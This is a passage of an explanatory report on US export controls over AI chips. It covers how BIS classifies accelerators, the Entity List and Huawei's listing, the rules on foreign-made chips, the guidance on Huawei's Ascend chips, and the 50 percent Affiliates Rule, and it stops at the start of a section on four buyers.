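# Business Ties to Blacklisted Chinese Companies and the Diversion of Controlled AI Chips

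## How the US controls AI chips, and how a business partner could matter

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, above all to China, and keeps a public list of companies that may not receive US-regulated goods without a government licence. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips, has been on that list since 2019. Many companies that buy AI chips are not on the list but have ties to companies that are. Some run their networks on Huawei equipment, sell Huawei services, or share an investor with Huawei. US policymakers worry that chips these buyers acquire lawfully, or the computing power they provide, will reach the listed companies. Whether such a tie has legal consequences depends on a handful of definitions, several of which are much older than the AI boom.

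### The agency, the regulations and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An "item" under the EAR can be a physical good, software, or technology (technical information).

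A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS separately defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation that lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets stated conditions. Most ordinary trade needs neither, and the exporter enters "NLR" ("no license required") on the export filing.

The regulations apply to exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item's user or purpose changes within a foreign country. A foreign direct product rule extends them to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in Malaysia can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

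An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. BIS publishes a licence review policy for each kind of case, explaining how officials will treat applications. Some applications get case-by-case review, in which officials weigh the particular transaction. Others face a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal, and many companies do not bother to apply.

### Which chips, and how BIS scores them

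Items on the US control list carry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. Many servers have a different code, often because they also contain encryption, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine ECCNs to cover products that contain a controlled chip. Here, "controlled accelerator" refers to both the chips and the servers that contain them.

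The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its fastest version, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip works twice as fast, and the score comes out the same, so little depends on which number format the manufacturer prefers to advertise. (Nvidia also publishes figures twice as high for calculations that skip over zeros. Those do not count.)

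A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of the two main paragraphs. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. If TPP were the only test, a designer could avoid the rule by splitting one big processor into several small ones, each below the threshold. BIS therefore also uses "performance density", which, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) explains, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The area counts only if the manufacturing process uses non-planar transistors, as modern processes do. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more.

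Paragraph 3A090.b covers less powerful chips. According to the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing Supercomputing Rules*, it applies to chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from 3A090 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which excludes most gaming graphics cards.

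After Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", US agencies in 2026 began to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, are the same AI chips as before.

### Where the chips are going

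An exporter selling a controlled accelerator has to check the destination, the company behind the buyer and the intended use. Even if one of these doesn't require a licence, the others still might.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The chip controls apply to Country Groups D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (countries that raise missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), but exempt some close partners that also appear in a favoured group. China is in D:5. According to its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*, BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China but Macau as a separate destination. The later rules therefore repeatedly refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

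In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the strongest chips everywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule was not formally rescinded until a new one replaced it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the result as a return to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 country groups with five additions: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of the five is under an arms embargo. BIS added them because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that chips pass to an unauthorised user, place or use. Companies with a head office or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

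A sale to a locally owned data centre in Germany or Japan, by contrast, needs no licence on account of its destination.

### Who is behind the buyer

If the licence requirement depended only on where the chips were sent, a Chinese company could avoid it by opening a subsidiary in a country outside the groups and buying there. Since 17 November 2023 BIS has therefore also required a licence to send controlled accelerators anywhere if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its head office in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The status of this "headquarters rule" was unclear for a time because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the strongest chips into a provision that BIS then declined to enforce, and exporters asked whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it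 did and stated that bona fide data centres need not stop using chips they already had. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that this guidance covers servers as well as bare chips.

Licence review is stricter for these subsidiaries than for some buyers in China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January, moved exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits. The rule sets strict conditions: an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and the recipient must screen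 its own customers so that no prohibited party can use the chips remotely. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The headquarters rule applies according to where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of whom the company trades with. It covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese parent even if the subsidiary has never dealt with Huawei. It does not cover a Malaysian-owned company, even one that buys all its routers from Huawei.

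The Entity List, by contrast, works by name. A licence requirement attaches to the company wherever it is, and for many entries it covers every item subject to the EAR, down to goods too ordinary to have an ECCN of their own. The trigger, in BIS's section on the list, is that a listed entity "is a party to a transaction", and the phrase has a closed meaning. BIS recognises four roles for this purpose:

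- the purchaser, who is abroad and contracts to buy the item;
- the intermediate consignee, an agent such as a freight forwarder or bank that takes possession of the item in order to deliver it;
- the ultimate consignee, the principal abroad who receives it;
- the end-user, the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" it.

A supplier of the purchaser is none of these, and neither is a shareholder or a lender that never takes possession of the goods. If Huawei sells network switches to a cloud company in Singapore and Nvidia sells the same company accelerators, Huawei is not a party to Nvidia's sale, and Huawei's listing has no direct effect on that sale. This narrow definition is the main reason a chip sale can be lawful even when the buyer has extensive, public ties to a listed company.

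Licence applicants must name every party to the transaction, and should include anyone they are unsure about, according to BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. A licence obtained without this disclosure is void. But the duty helps only when somebody applies, and an exporter may never have reason to file anything if the buyer is outside the controlled destinations, has no Chinese parent and is not on the list.

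### What the chips are for, and what the exporter knows

Some uses require a licence even when the destination and buyer do not. The older examples are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS announced that these controls can apply to AI training, so an exporter may need a licence for chips that will train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The law firm Covington stresses that this policy applies only if the exporter knows the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The broader rule of November 2026 adds a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies, even where nobody suspects a weapons or military purpose. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies.

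These controls depend heavily on "knowledge", which BIS defines broadly. It includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards or willfully avoids facts. An exporter who notices that the buyer's delivery address is a forwarding company, and deliberately does not ask why, may have knowledge in this sense. BIS advises companies to begin by looking for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an item is heading for an improper user, use or place.

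Knowledge also matters outside the end-use controls, because the EAR forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If a seller has good reason to think that a buyer will pass the chips to Huawei, the fact that the buyer is unlisted does not protect the seller. The case is harder when the seller knows only that the buyer does business with Huawei. Buying switches from Huawei does not make it highly probable that a company will pass its accelerators to Huawei, and an exporter who treated every such link as knowledge would have few customers left in large parts of Asia and the Gulf. The definition of knowledge gives no numerical threshold, so how many links, and of what kind, amount to a high probability is a matter of judgement.

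The Entity List's licence requirement applies even when an exporter doesn't know it is shipping to a listed end-user.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is far lower than proof in court. American judges also use "specific and articulable facts" to describe what a police officer needs to stop somebody in the street.

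The committee can add a company by majority vote, but removing one or modifying an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. BIS does not have to give notice or invite comment before adding a company. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities, 23 of them in China. The additions took effect on 12 September 2025, four days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Each entry states which items need a licence and which review policy applies, usually a presumption of denial. A listed company may request removal in writing. BIS can also act more quietly by telling an exporter directly that a specific company or address requires a licence.

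Dealings with a listed company do not by themselves make a chip sale unlawful, but they can lead to a listing, as several of the September 2025 additions show. The committee added two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two listed units of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. It added four NetForward companies because they "pose a risk of circumvention of export controls and diversion", although no completed diversion was on record. It also added Shanghai Suochen Information Technology and Hong Kong DEMX for developing engineering software for customers in China's military industry, some of which were themselves listed. BIS did not allege that these two had passed on any American goods.

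Under wording already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), those who act on behalf of a company that meets the standard for listing can be added to the list too. A foreign company can be listed "even where no export violation occurs", according to a note on the May 2025 policy by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An unlisted partner's position is therefore less secure than the narrow definition of a party suggests. Its purchases may be lawful today, but the committee can change that without warning by a majority vote to list it.

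### The ties, and what could pass through them

Different kinds of ties between an unlisted partner and a listed company have quite different implications for a chip sale. The table assumes the buyer is in a country with no destination requirement.

| Tie | Example | Does the tie alone create a licence requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A listed company owns 60 percent of the buyer | Not under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended; yes under the headquarters rule if the ultimate parent's head office is in D:5 or Macau |
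| Investment | A listed company holds 5 percent of the buyer, or lends it money | No |
| Purchase of equipment | The buyer's data centre runs on a listed company's network switches | No |
| Sale of services | The buyer maintains software for a listed company | No, though the committee may treat it as grounds for listing |
| Shared staff or premises | The two companies share engineers, or an office | Staff: no. Premises: yes, if BIS has put the address itself on the list |

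The last row reflects BIS's little-known power to list an address without naming a company. BIS may do this when several listed companies use the same address, or when it does not know the name of the company there. Every company that uses the address then needs a licence. BIS created this power for places with a high risk of diversion, and this is the only case in which proximity to a listed company alone has an automatic effect.

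A business tie does not by itself give a listed company computing power. The company gains from its partner's chips only if something passes between them, and this can happen in four ways.

The simplest method is physical reshipment, in which the partner takes delivery of the hardware and sends it on. According to BIS, GMC and Jicun did this with chipmaking machines, and a company can do the same with servers. Doing so without a licence is illegal, and the hardware will be missing from where it is supposed to be.

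Remote access lets a customer use chips that never leave the data centre. For example, a partner could install a thousand H100s in a data centre outside China and rent them over the network to a customer that trains its model from an office in Shenzhen. The definition of an end-user, somebody who both receives and uses the item, does not fit this customer well because it never receives the chips. In a press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said the purpose was to ensure that remote computing in third countries cannot circumvent the existing restrictions.

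A listed company may also want chips of its own design but have no factory willing to make them. An unlisted partner can order them in its own name from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and hand over the finished product. The foundry sees a design file and a customer with a clean record. BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or the foundry can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. The November 2026 rule narrowed those other ways.

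A business partner could also give a listed company know-how without transferring any chips. The EAR treats technology as an item, so a partner that emails controlled design data to a listed company has exported or reexported it, just as if it had shipped hardware. But much useful know-how is not controlled data. Engineers who have spent two years keeping a cluster of ten thousand accelerators running know which faults to expect and how to divide a training run among the machines, and they take that experience with them if their employer lends them to a listed company.

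## Huawei's 2019 listing: what it forbids and what it leaves lawful for Huawei's partners

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019 over its alleged dealings with Iran, not over AI chips. The official notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), relies on a 13-count indictment of Huawei in a federal court in New York. Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that Huawei knowingly caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without a Treasury licence, and that it conspired with an Iran-based affiliate to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces the sanctions. An indictment is not proof, but the End-User Review Committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company meets the criteria for listing, and it decided it had such cause.

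On the same day, BIS listed 68 of Huawei's affiliates outside the United States, in 26 destinations from Belgium to Vietnam. The committee found that they posed a significant risk "due to their relationship with Huawei", and reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use them to get around its own listing. BIS did not make a separate accusation against each affiliate. They included HiSilicon, which designs Huawei's chips, a small-loan company and two training schools. All the entries had the same terms: a licence requirement for every item subject to the EAR, almost no exceptions, and a presumption of denial.

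BIS added 46 more affiliates on 19 August 2019, listing 19 of them under Huawei's existing entry. Counts of "Huawei entries" differ because one entry can cover several companies. By May 2020, 93 entries covered 115 companies. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added another 38 on 17 August 2020, bringing the total to 153 companies including Huawei itself. Of these 38, 22 were units of Huawei Cloud, in places such as Singapore, Mexico and South Africa, and 12 were "OpenLabs", centres where Huawei develops products with its partners. The cloud units matter most for AI chips because a foreign data-centre company is likely to have them as neighbours, competitors or customers.

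Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020) notes that some Huawei subsidiaries and affiliates are not on the Entity List.

### Fifteen months of grace for Huawei's customers

The listing created an immediate problem for companies that already used Huawei equipment, because keeping a network running means sending the manufacturer software, technical data and faulty parts, some of which are subject to the EAR. Within days BIS (2019) issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission for certain dealings with the listed Huawei companies. By 2020 it covered the operation of existing networks, support for phones and home equipment already in use, and cybersecurity research. The last extension, BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to 13 August 2020.

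Before letting the licence lapse, BIS asked for comments and received 25. All 13 from companies and trade associations supported the licence. The other 12, from individuals and anonymous writers, were highly critical of Huawei, the licence or the department that had issued it. Some commenters, including an association of rural wireless carriers, reported that up to a quarter of rural carriers in the United States were using Huawei equipment. Congress had already authorised $1 billion to remove and replace such equipment. BIS replied that it had meant the licence to give companies time to switch suppliers, and it made only the cybersecurity permission permanent.

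The temporary licence covered what Huawei's customers sent to Huawei. It did not need to cover purchases from Huawei, because BIS had not required a licence simply to buy from the company.

### How the listing came to cover chips made in Taiwan

The 2019 listing left a large gap because it applied only to items subject to the EAR. A chip made abroad was subject to the EAR only in limited cases, such as when it contained more than a set share of controlled American content, or when it was the direct product of certain sensitive American technology and was going to certain countries. HiSilicon could therefore design a processor in Shenzhen, order it from TSMC, the largest Taiwanese foundry, and usually take delivery without an American licence, even though American companies had supplied the design software and many of the factory's machines.

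BIS closed part of this gap with a rule effective on 15 May 2020, BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). The Entity List is a table, and the rule added a small "1" to the licence column of each Huawei entry. The footnote it points to extends US control to certain foreign-made goods. In its first version there were two ways in:

- Huawei had produced or developed the item with specified American technology or software. A circuit design drawn up with American electronic design automation software, the programs engineers use to lay out chips, would qualify.
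- A foreign factory had made the item to a Huawei design, and the factory, or a major component of it, was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.

In both cases the exporter also had to know that the item was destined for a company with the footnote.

The factory test is the one that applied in Taiwan. BIS gave the example of a foundry outside the United States that makes a chip to a listed company's design. Neither the foundry nor its equipment has to be American, as long as the equipment was built from American technology. The equipment must be "essential" to production, but BIS told a commenter who asked for a definition that any of the specified equipment used at any stage of production counts, including inspection and testing. No advanced foundry could avoid such equipment. Chips already in production on 15 May could still go to Huawei without a licence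 until 14 September.

Since the factory test depended on who had designed the chip, Huawei could still buy a finished processor that another company had designed and a Taiwanese foundry had made. Some commenters warned BIS that Huawei could go on buying foreign-made goods. One pointed out that several companies usually contribute to a design, which makes it hard to decide whose it is. On 17 August 2020 BIS dropped the design condition. The control now covers the output of such a factory "no matter from whose design", and it applies if the exporter knows either of two things:

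- A company with the footnote is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser, consignee or end-user (the party test).
- The item will go into, or help to develop or produce, any part, component or equipment that such a company produces, purchases or orders (the product test).

The product test matters to Huawei's partners because it can apply to sales in which Huawei is not a party. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry makes an image sensor, and the sensor's designer sells it to an unlisted Vietnamese company that assembles camera modules. If the designer knows that Huawei has ordered the modules, the sale needs a licence. The seller has some protection because the footnote, unlike the ordinary Entity List requirement, applies only where the exporter has such knowledge.

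BIS refused an industry request to exempt older generations of chips. It promised case-by-case review for items that can support telecoms equipment only below the 5G level, but everything else faces a presumption of denial. The rule ended Huawei's open orders at TSMC, though dies made there later reached Huawei through an unlisted company's order.

Some other entries carry a "footnote 4", which BIS introduced in October 2022 for Chinese supercomputing organisations and has since applied to other companies in advanced computing. It works almost exactly like footnote 1, with the same party test and product test, but its list of American technologies also includes encryption. Only footnote 1 has the milder policy for pre-5G equipment. Footnotes 3 and 5 have their own foreign direct product rules. Footnote 3 covers military end-users in Russia and Belarus, and footnote 5, which BIS added in December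 2024, covers certain Chinese companies involved in chipmaking. Any of these footnotes can extend US controls to foreign-made goods that the listing alone would not cover, so an exporter who checks only the names on the list can miss a licence requirement.

### The 2025 guidance on Huawei's own AI chips

The 2019 and 2020 rules restrict what Huawei can obtain. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, addresses the use of chips that Huawei sells. It warns companies "in the United States and abroad" that using three of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, may break US law.

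General Prohibition 10 is the EAR's ban on proceeding in the knowledge of a violation. It extends to buying, using, storing, financing, transporting and servicing the item concerned, and it resembles the law on stolen goods. The buyer had no part in the original offence but may not deal in the proceeds. BIS applies it to Ascend chips as follows:

1. Chips this powerful fall under 3A090. Their designers probably used American software, or the factory probably used machines derived from American technology, so the chips are likely to be subject to the EAR wherever the factory is.
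2. The designer probably needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory probably needed one to send back the finished chips. The participation of a company with footnote 1 or footnote 4 would require a licence too.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, the making of the chip probably involved at least one violation.
4. BIS has now told everyone so. Anyone who goes on to use the chip is aware of a high probability of a violation, which is what the EAR mean by knowledge.

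The three models are only examples. The presumption covers any chip at the 3A090 level from a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, so it also covers the newer, unlisted Ascend 950 if that chip reaches the 3A090 level. BIS tells prospective users to confirm with their supplier that both the transfer of the design and the return of the chips were authorised. Given the presumption of denial, few suppliers of Ascend chips are likely to have that authorisation. BIS will not act against somebody who obtains a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

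*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum 2025), by a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, describes a precedent for the last step in this reasoning. Lichtenbaum writes that General Prohibition 10 had typically come up when a company discovered its own violation and needed permission to keep handling the goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of the rules, which put the whole industry on notice not to service them. The Ascend guidance also puts industry on notice, but on weaker evidence. BIS could point to flights by particular aircraft, whereas for Ascend chips it infers a violation from how such chips are normally made and applies that inference to the whole class.

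BIS has changed its public wording once. The Decoder reported in May 2025 that using the chips "anywhere in the world" could break the rules, and TIMEWELL, a vendor of export-control software, says BIS has since withdrawn the "anywhere" language. The change made little practical difference because the guidance still addresses people and companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* treats the prohibition as applying to both American and foreign users.

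BIS officials have gone further than the text in conversations with industry groups. According to Lichtenbaum, they said a company would risk enforcement if it supplied any item for a third party to build into a server containing one of these chips. They also said that updating software on such a computer would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. He finds the legal basis unclear, since supplying a power unit for a server is arguably not using or servicing its processor. He asked BIS to put its interpretation in writing, and suggests companies find out whether their customers have such chips and get confirmation from those that do. A foreign company that installs Ascend chips may therefore have trouble with its American suppliers well before BIS contacts it.

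Malaysia may soon test the guidance. In September 2026 it was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip was the 910C, one of the three BIS had named. No deal had been signed, and Stan (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government had yet openly defied the American warning.

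### Six dealings with Huawei

The table gives the legal position in early December 2026 for six things a hypothetical, locally owned cloud company in South Africa might do. The company is not on the Entity List, and accelerators do not need a licence simply because they are going to South Africa.

| Act | Is a licence needed? | Provision | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying Huawei network equipment | Not normally | General Prohibition 10, if the buyer knows of a violation | Fairly sure |
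| Taking a minority investment from Huawei | No | None | Very sure |
| Selling Nvidia servers to Huawei | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Entity List, footnote 1 and headquarters rule | Certain |
| Renting computing time to Huawei | Yes for supplying the chips, if the volume is significant | November 2026 data-centre rule; sometimes footnote 1 | Sure for large volumes, less so for small ones |
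| Housing Nvidia servers in a building run on Huawei equipment | No | None | Very sure for ordinary network equipment |
| Using Huawei's Ascend chips | Yes, BIS presumes | General Prohibition 10 | Sure of BIS's position, less so of its legal basis |

Buying switches from Huawei is lawful because the Entity List restricts only what goes to a listed company. But if the South African company sends a broken switch back for repair, Huawei becomes the consignee, and the sender may need a licence for any part inside that is subject to the EAR.

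The table says only "fairly sure" because the reasoning behind the Ascend guidance does not depend on the chips being AI chips. Since September 2020, a foundry using American-derived machines has needed a licence to make almost any chip for Huawei, including the processors in a network switch. If a foundry made those processors without a licence, General Prohibition 10 would apply to a buyer who knew it. BIS has set out a presumption only for chips at the 3A090 level, so an ordinary buyer of switches has no official notice of a probable violation. BIS could change that by publishing more guidance.

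The listing does not bar Huawei from investing in the South African company, because money is not an item under the EAR and a minority shareholder is not a party to the company's chip purchases. That conclusion changes if Huawei becomes the ultimate parent, because the headquarters rule then applies, or if Huawei uses its position to obtain controlled technical data, which would be an export of technology to a listed company.

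The listing most clearly restricts sales of Nvidia servers to Huawei. The South African company would need a licence even to sell used servers to Huawei Cloud's local unit, which is itself on the list. It would also need one to sell them to an unlisted Huawei subsidiary, because the headquarters rule for these chips covers affiliates missing from the list.

Renting out computing time is harder to classify, because Huawei would use the servers without receiving them. Until November 2026, providers could usually do this without a licence, although BIS had warned in May 2025 about training models for weapons or military intelligence. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* read that warning as notice to cloud companies that Chinese customers might have such purposes, which could help BIS show knowledge later. The November 2026 rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing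 power to Chinese companies, so it clearly covers a large contract with Huawei. It requires a licence for the chips going into the data centre, not for the rental.

Footnote 1 can also apply to a rental, regardless of volume. If Huawei wants the servers in order to design its next processor, then on a plain reading of the product test they will help to develop a component that Huawei produces, and a supplier who knows this needs a licence to deliver them. The test fits less well if Huawei wants to train a language model, because a model is not a part, a component or a piece of equipment.

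Housing Nvidia servers in the same building as Huawei routers requires no licence, because sharing a building doesn't make Huawei a consignee or an end-user. The product test doesn't apply either, since connecting a server to a Huawei switch doesn't make it part of the switch. But a supplier would need a licence to deliver Nvidia cards if it knew they would be fitted into a server that Huawei built, because the cards would then go into equipment that Huawei produces. If Huawei's engineers run the data centre and take delivery of the servers for the owner, Huawei could be an intermediate consignee, so an exporter would want to know who will receive the shipment.

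It is uncertain how far the presumption about Ascend chips would hold up. BIS has said that it may punish unauthorised use. A user could answer that the violation is only probable, or that a particular chip came from a stockpile that needed no licence. But the South African company would be making this argument while depending on American suppliers, who have reason to avoid the risk. A firm that wants both Nvidia and Ascend servers therefore faces much more risk than one that has Nvidia servers and Huawei switches.

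### Whether a listing should count against partners

Some of the law's critics want substantial business with Huawei to be enough to restrict a company's access to American chips. BIS has already accepted a version of this argument for Huawei's affiliates, listing 152 of them largely because of their relationship with Huawei, on the theory that Huawei would otherwise act through them. A partner that depends on Huawei for equipment, credit and engineers might be nearly as easy for Huawei to use. The history of the rules also gives some support to a broader approach. BIS restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, found that foreign-made chips were still reaching the company, restricted the ones Huawei had designed, and then had to restrict the others three months later. Even then, an unlisted company could place an order at TSMC.

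The analogy between a partner and an affiliate is weak, though. Huawei can give orders to a subsidiary, but a telecoms company that bought its routers has its own owners, who would risk their supply of American technology by helping Huawei and usually have little to gain from it. Nobody proposed to treat rural carriers in the United States as extensions of Huawei, although they ran its equipment and lobbied to keep exchanging software with it. The government gave them time and promised them money to replace the equipment. Treating an African or Asian carrier with the same routers as a diversion risk would require some further fact about that carrier.

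Exporters would also struggle to apply such a rule. In 2020, companies trying to determine whether chips would end up in Huawei's products asked BIS how they could look so deeply into the supply chains of their customers and suppliers. BIS referred them to its definition of knowledge and its "know your customer" guidance. They would have to look even further to find out which customers have bought anything substantial from Huawei.

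A country that cannot buy from Nvidia because of its Huawei network has an obvious alternative in Huawei, which now sells AI chips as well as routers. The US government appears to see this danger. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported that when Huawei bid to send 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt, the State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei already had two listed units in Cairo by then. A strict rule on ties could have excluded some of the customers that American officials were trying to win.

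On balance, the case for automatic restrictions is good where Huawei controls a company or the company orders goods on Huawei's behalf, but poor where the only tie is a purchase of network equipment. Existing rules already cover many of the cases involving control or orders for Huawei. Other companies fall in between because they share staff with Huawei, rely on its credit or rent computing power to it, and for them the details of the relationship matter more than its existence. Officials can ask about those details and make access to American chips conditional on ending a particular tie, as they did when they pressed G42, the Emirati AI company, to give up its Huawei equipment.

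## When a listed company owns the buyer: the 50 percent rule and Inspur's American unit

Ownership is the only business tie for which BIS has written an automatic test. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the Entity List to every foreign company in which listed companies together own at least half. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips because the headquarters rule already covers most of the same buyers. Neither rule covers American companies with Chinese owners, such as Aivres, which has exported billions of dollars' worth of servers.

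### The "legally distinct" standard

BIS used what it calls the "legally distinct" standard before the Affiliates Rule, and has used it again during the rule's suspension. Under that standard, a listing covers the named company and any branch in the same country that is not a separate legal entity, even if the branch does business under another name. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so the listing does not cover it unless BIS lists it too.

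The standard is narrow even for branches. BIS gave the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia when it published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025). Under the old standard, an exporter could supply the Malaysian office without a licence unless BIS had listed that office separately or there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

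A listed company could therefore escape much of its listing by registering a new company. BIS responded by listing affiliates individually, including 152 of Huawei's, but adding a new affiliate required another rule, and the listed company could register the next one while BIS wrote it.

BIS listed Inspur Group, China's largest server maker, in March 2023. Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters found chip suppliers trying to work out whether they also had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, above all Inspur Electronic Information Industry, whose shares trade in Shenzhen. The listing did not automatically cover Inspur Electronic. BIS took until March 2025 to list six Inspur subsidiaries, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Inspur Electronic was one of them. During those two years, suppliers could lawfully sell Inspur Electronic anything that did not need a licence for some other reason.

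### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Under it, a foreign company is subject to Entity List restrictions if listed companies own 50 percent or more of it, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". Companies that are restricted only because of who owns them count as owners in their turn. An exporter can therefore work down a corporate chart one company at a time, asking the same thing at each step:

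Sum of the shares held by listed or restricted companies ≥ 50 percent?

If one or more listed companies own at least 50 percent of a company, that company is restricted too, and the exporter then applies the same test to whatever it owns. The rule does not extend to a listed company's parent or to a sister company under the same unlisted parent, although BIS advises caution with parents. If BIS has listed an address without naming the companies there, the rule does not cover their subsidiaries elsewhere.

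A restricted company is subject to its owners' licence terms. Where these differ, the strictest terms apply, regardless of which owner has the larger share. A licence exception does not apply if it is open to only one of several listed owners.

A firm covered by the 50 percent rule also inherits any footnote that extends US control to foreign-made goods, even if only one of its listed owners has one. If a listed company without such a footnote holds 49 percent of a firm and Huawei holds 1 percent, their combined stake reaches the threshold, and the firm becomes subject to the same foreign direct product rule as Huawei.

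Exporters often cannot find out who owns a private company abroad. BIS therefore added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its "know your customer" guidance. It applies when an exporter knows that a customer has a listed owner but not how large the owner's share is. The exporter must then determine the percentage. If it cannot, it must treat the customer as restricted and either obtain a licence, if the owner's entry requires one, or find a licence exception. In a licence application, the exporter must name the listed owner and explain how it tried to determine the share. If BIS finds that the share is below 50 percent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required.

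Liability is strict, so selling to a company half-owned by a listed one is a violation even if the exporter didn't know about the listed owner. The exporter's lack of knowledge can only reduce the penalty.

BIS allowed some exceptions. The End-User Review Committee can exempt a particular affiliate, or all the affiliates of a particular listed company, if it sees no significant risk of diversion to the owner. A temporary licence also covered many shipments to allied countries and to joint ventures with American or allied partners until 1 December 2025. Because that date has passed, the rule will not include this relief if it returns in its original form.

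### Four buyers

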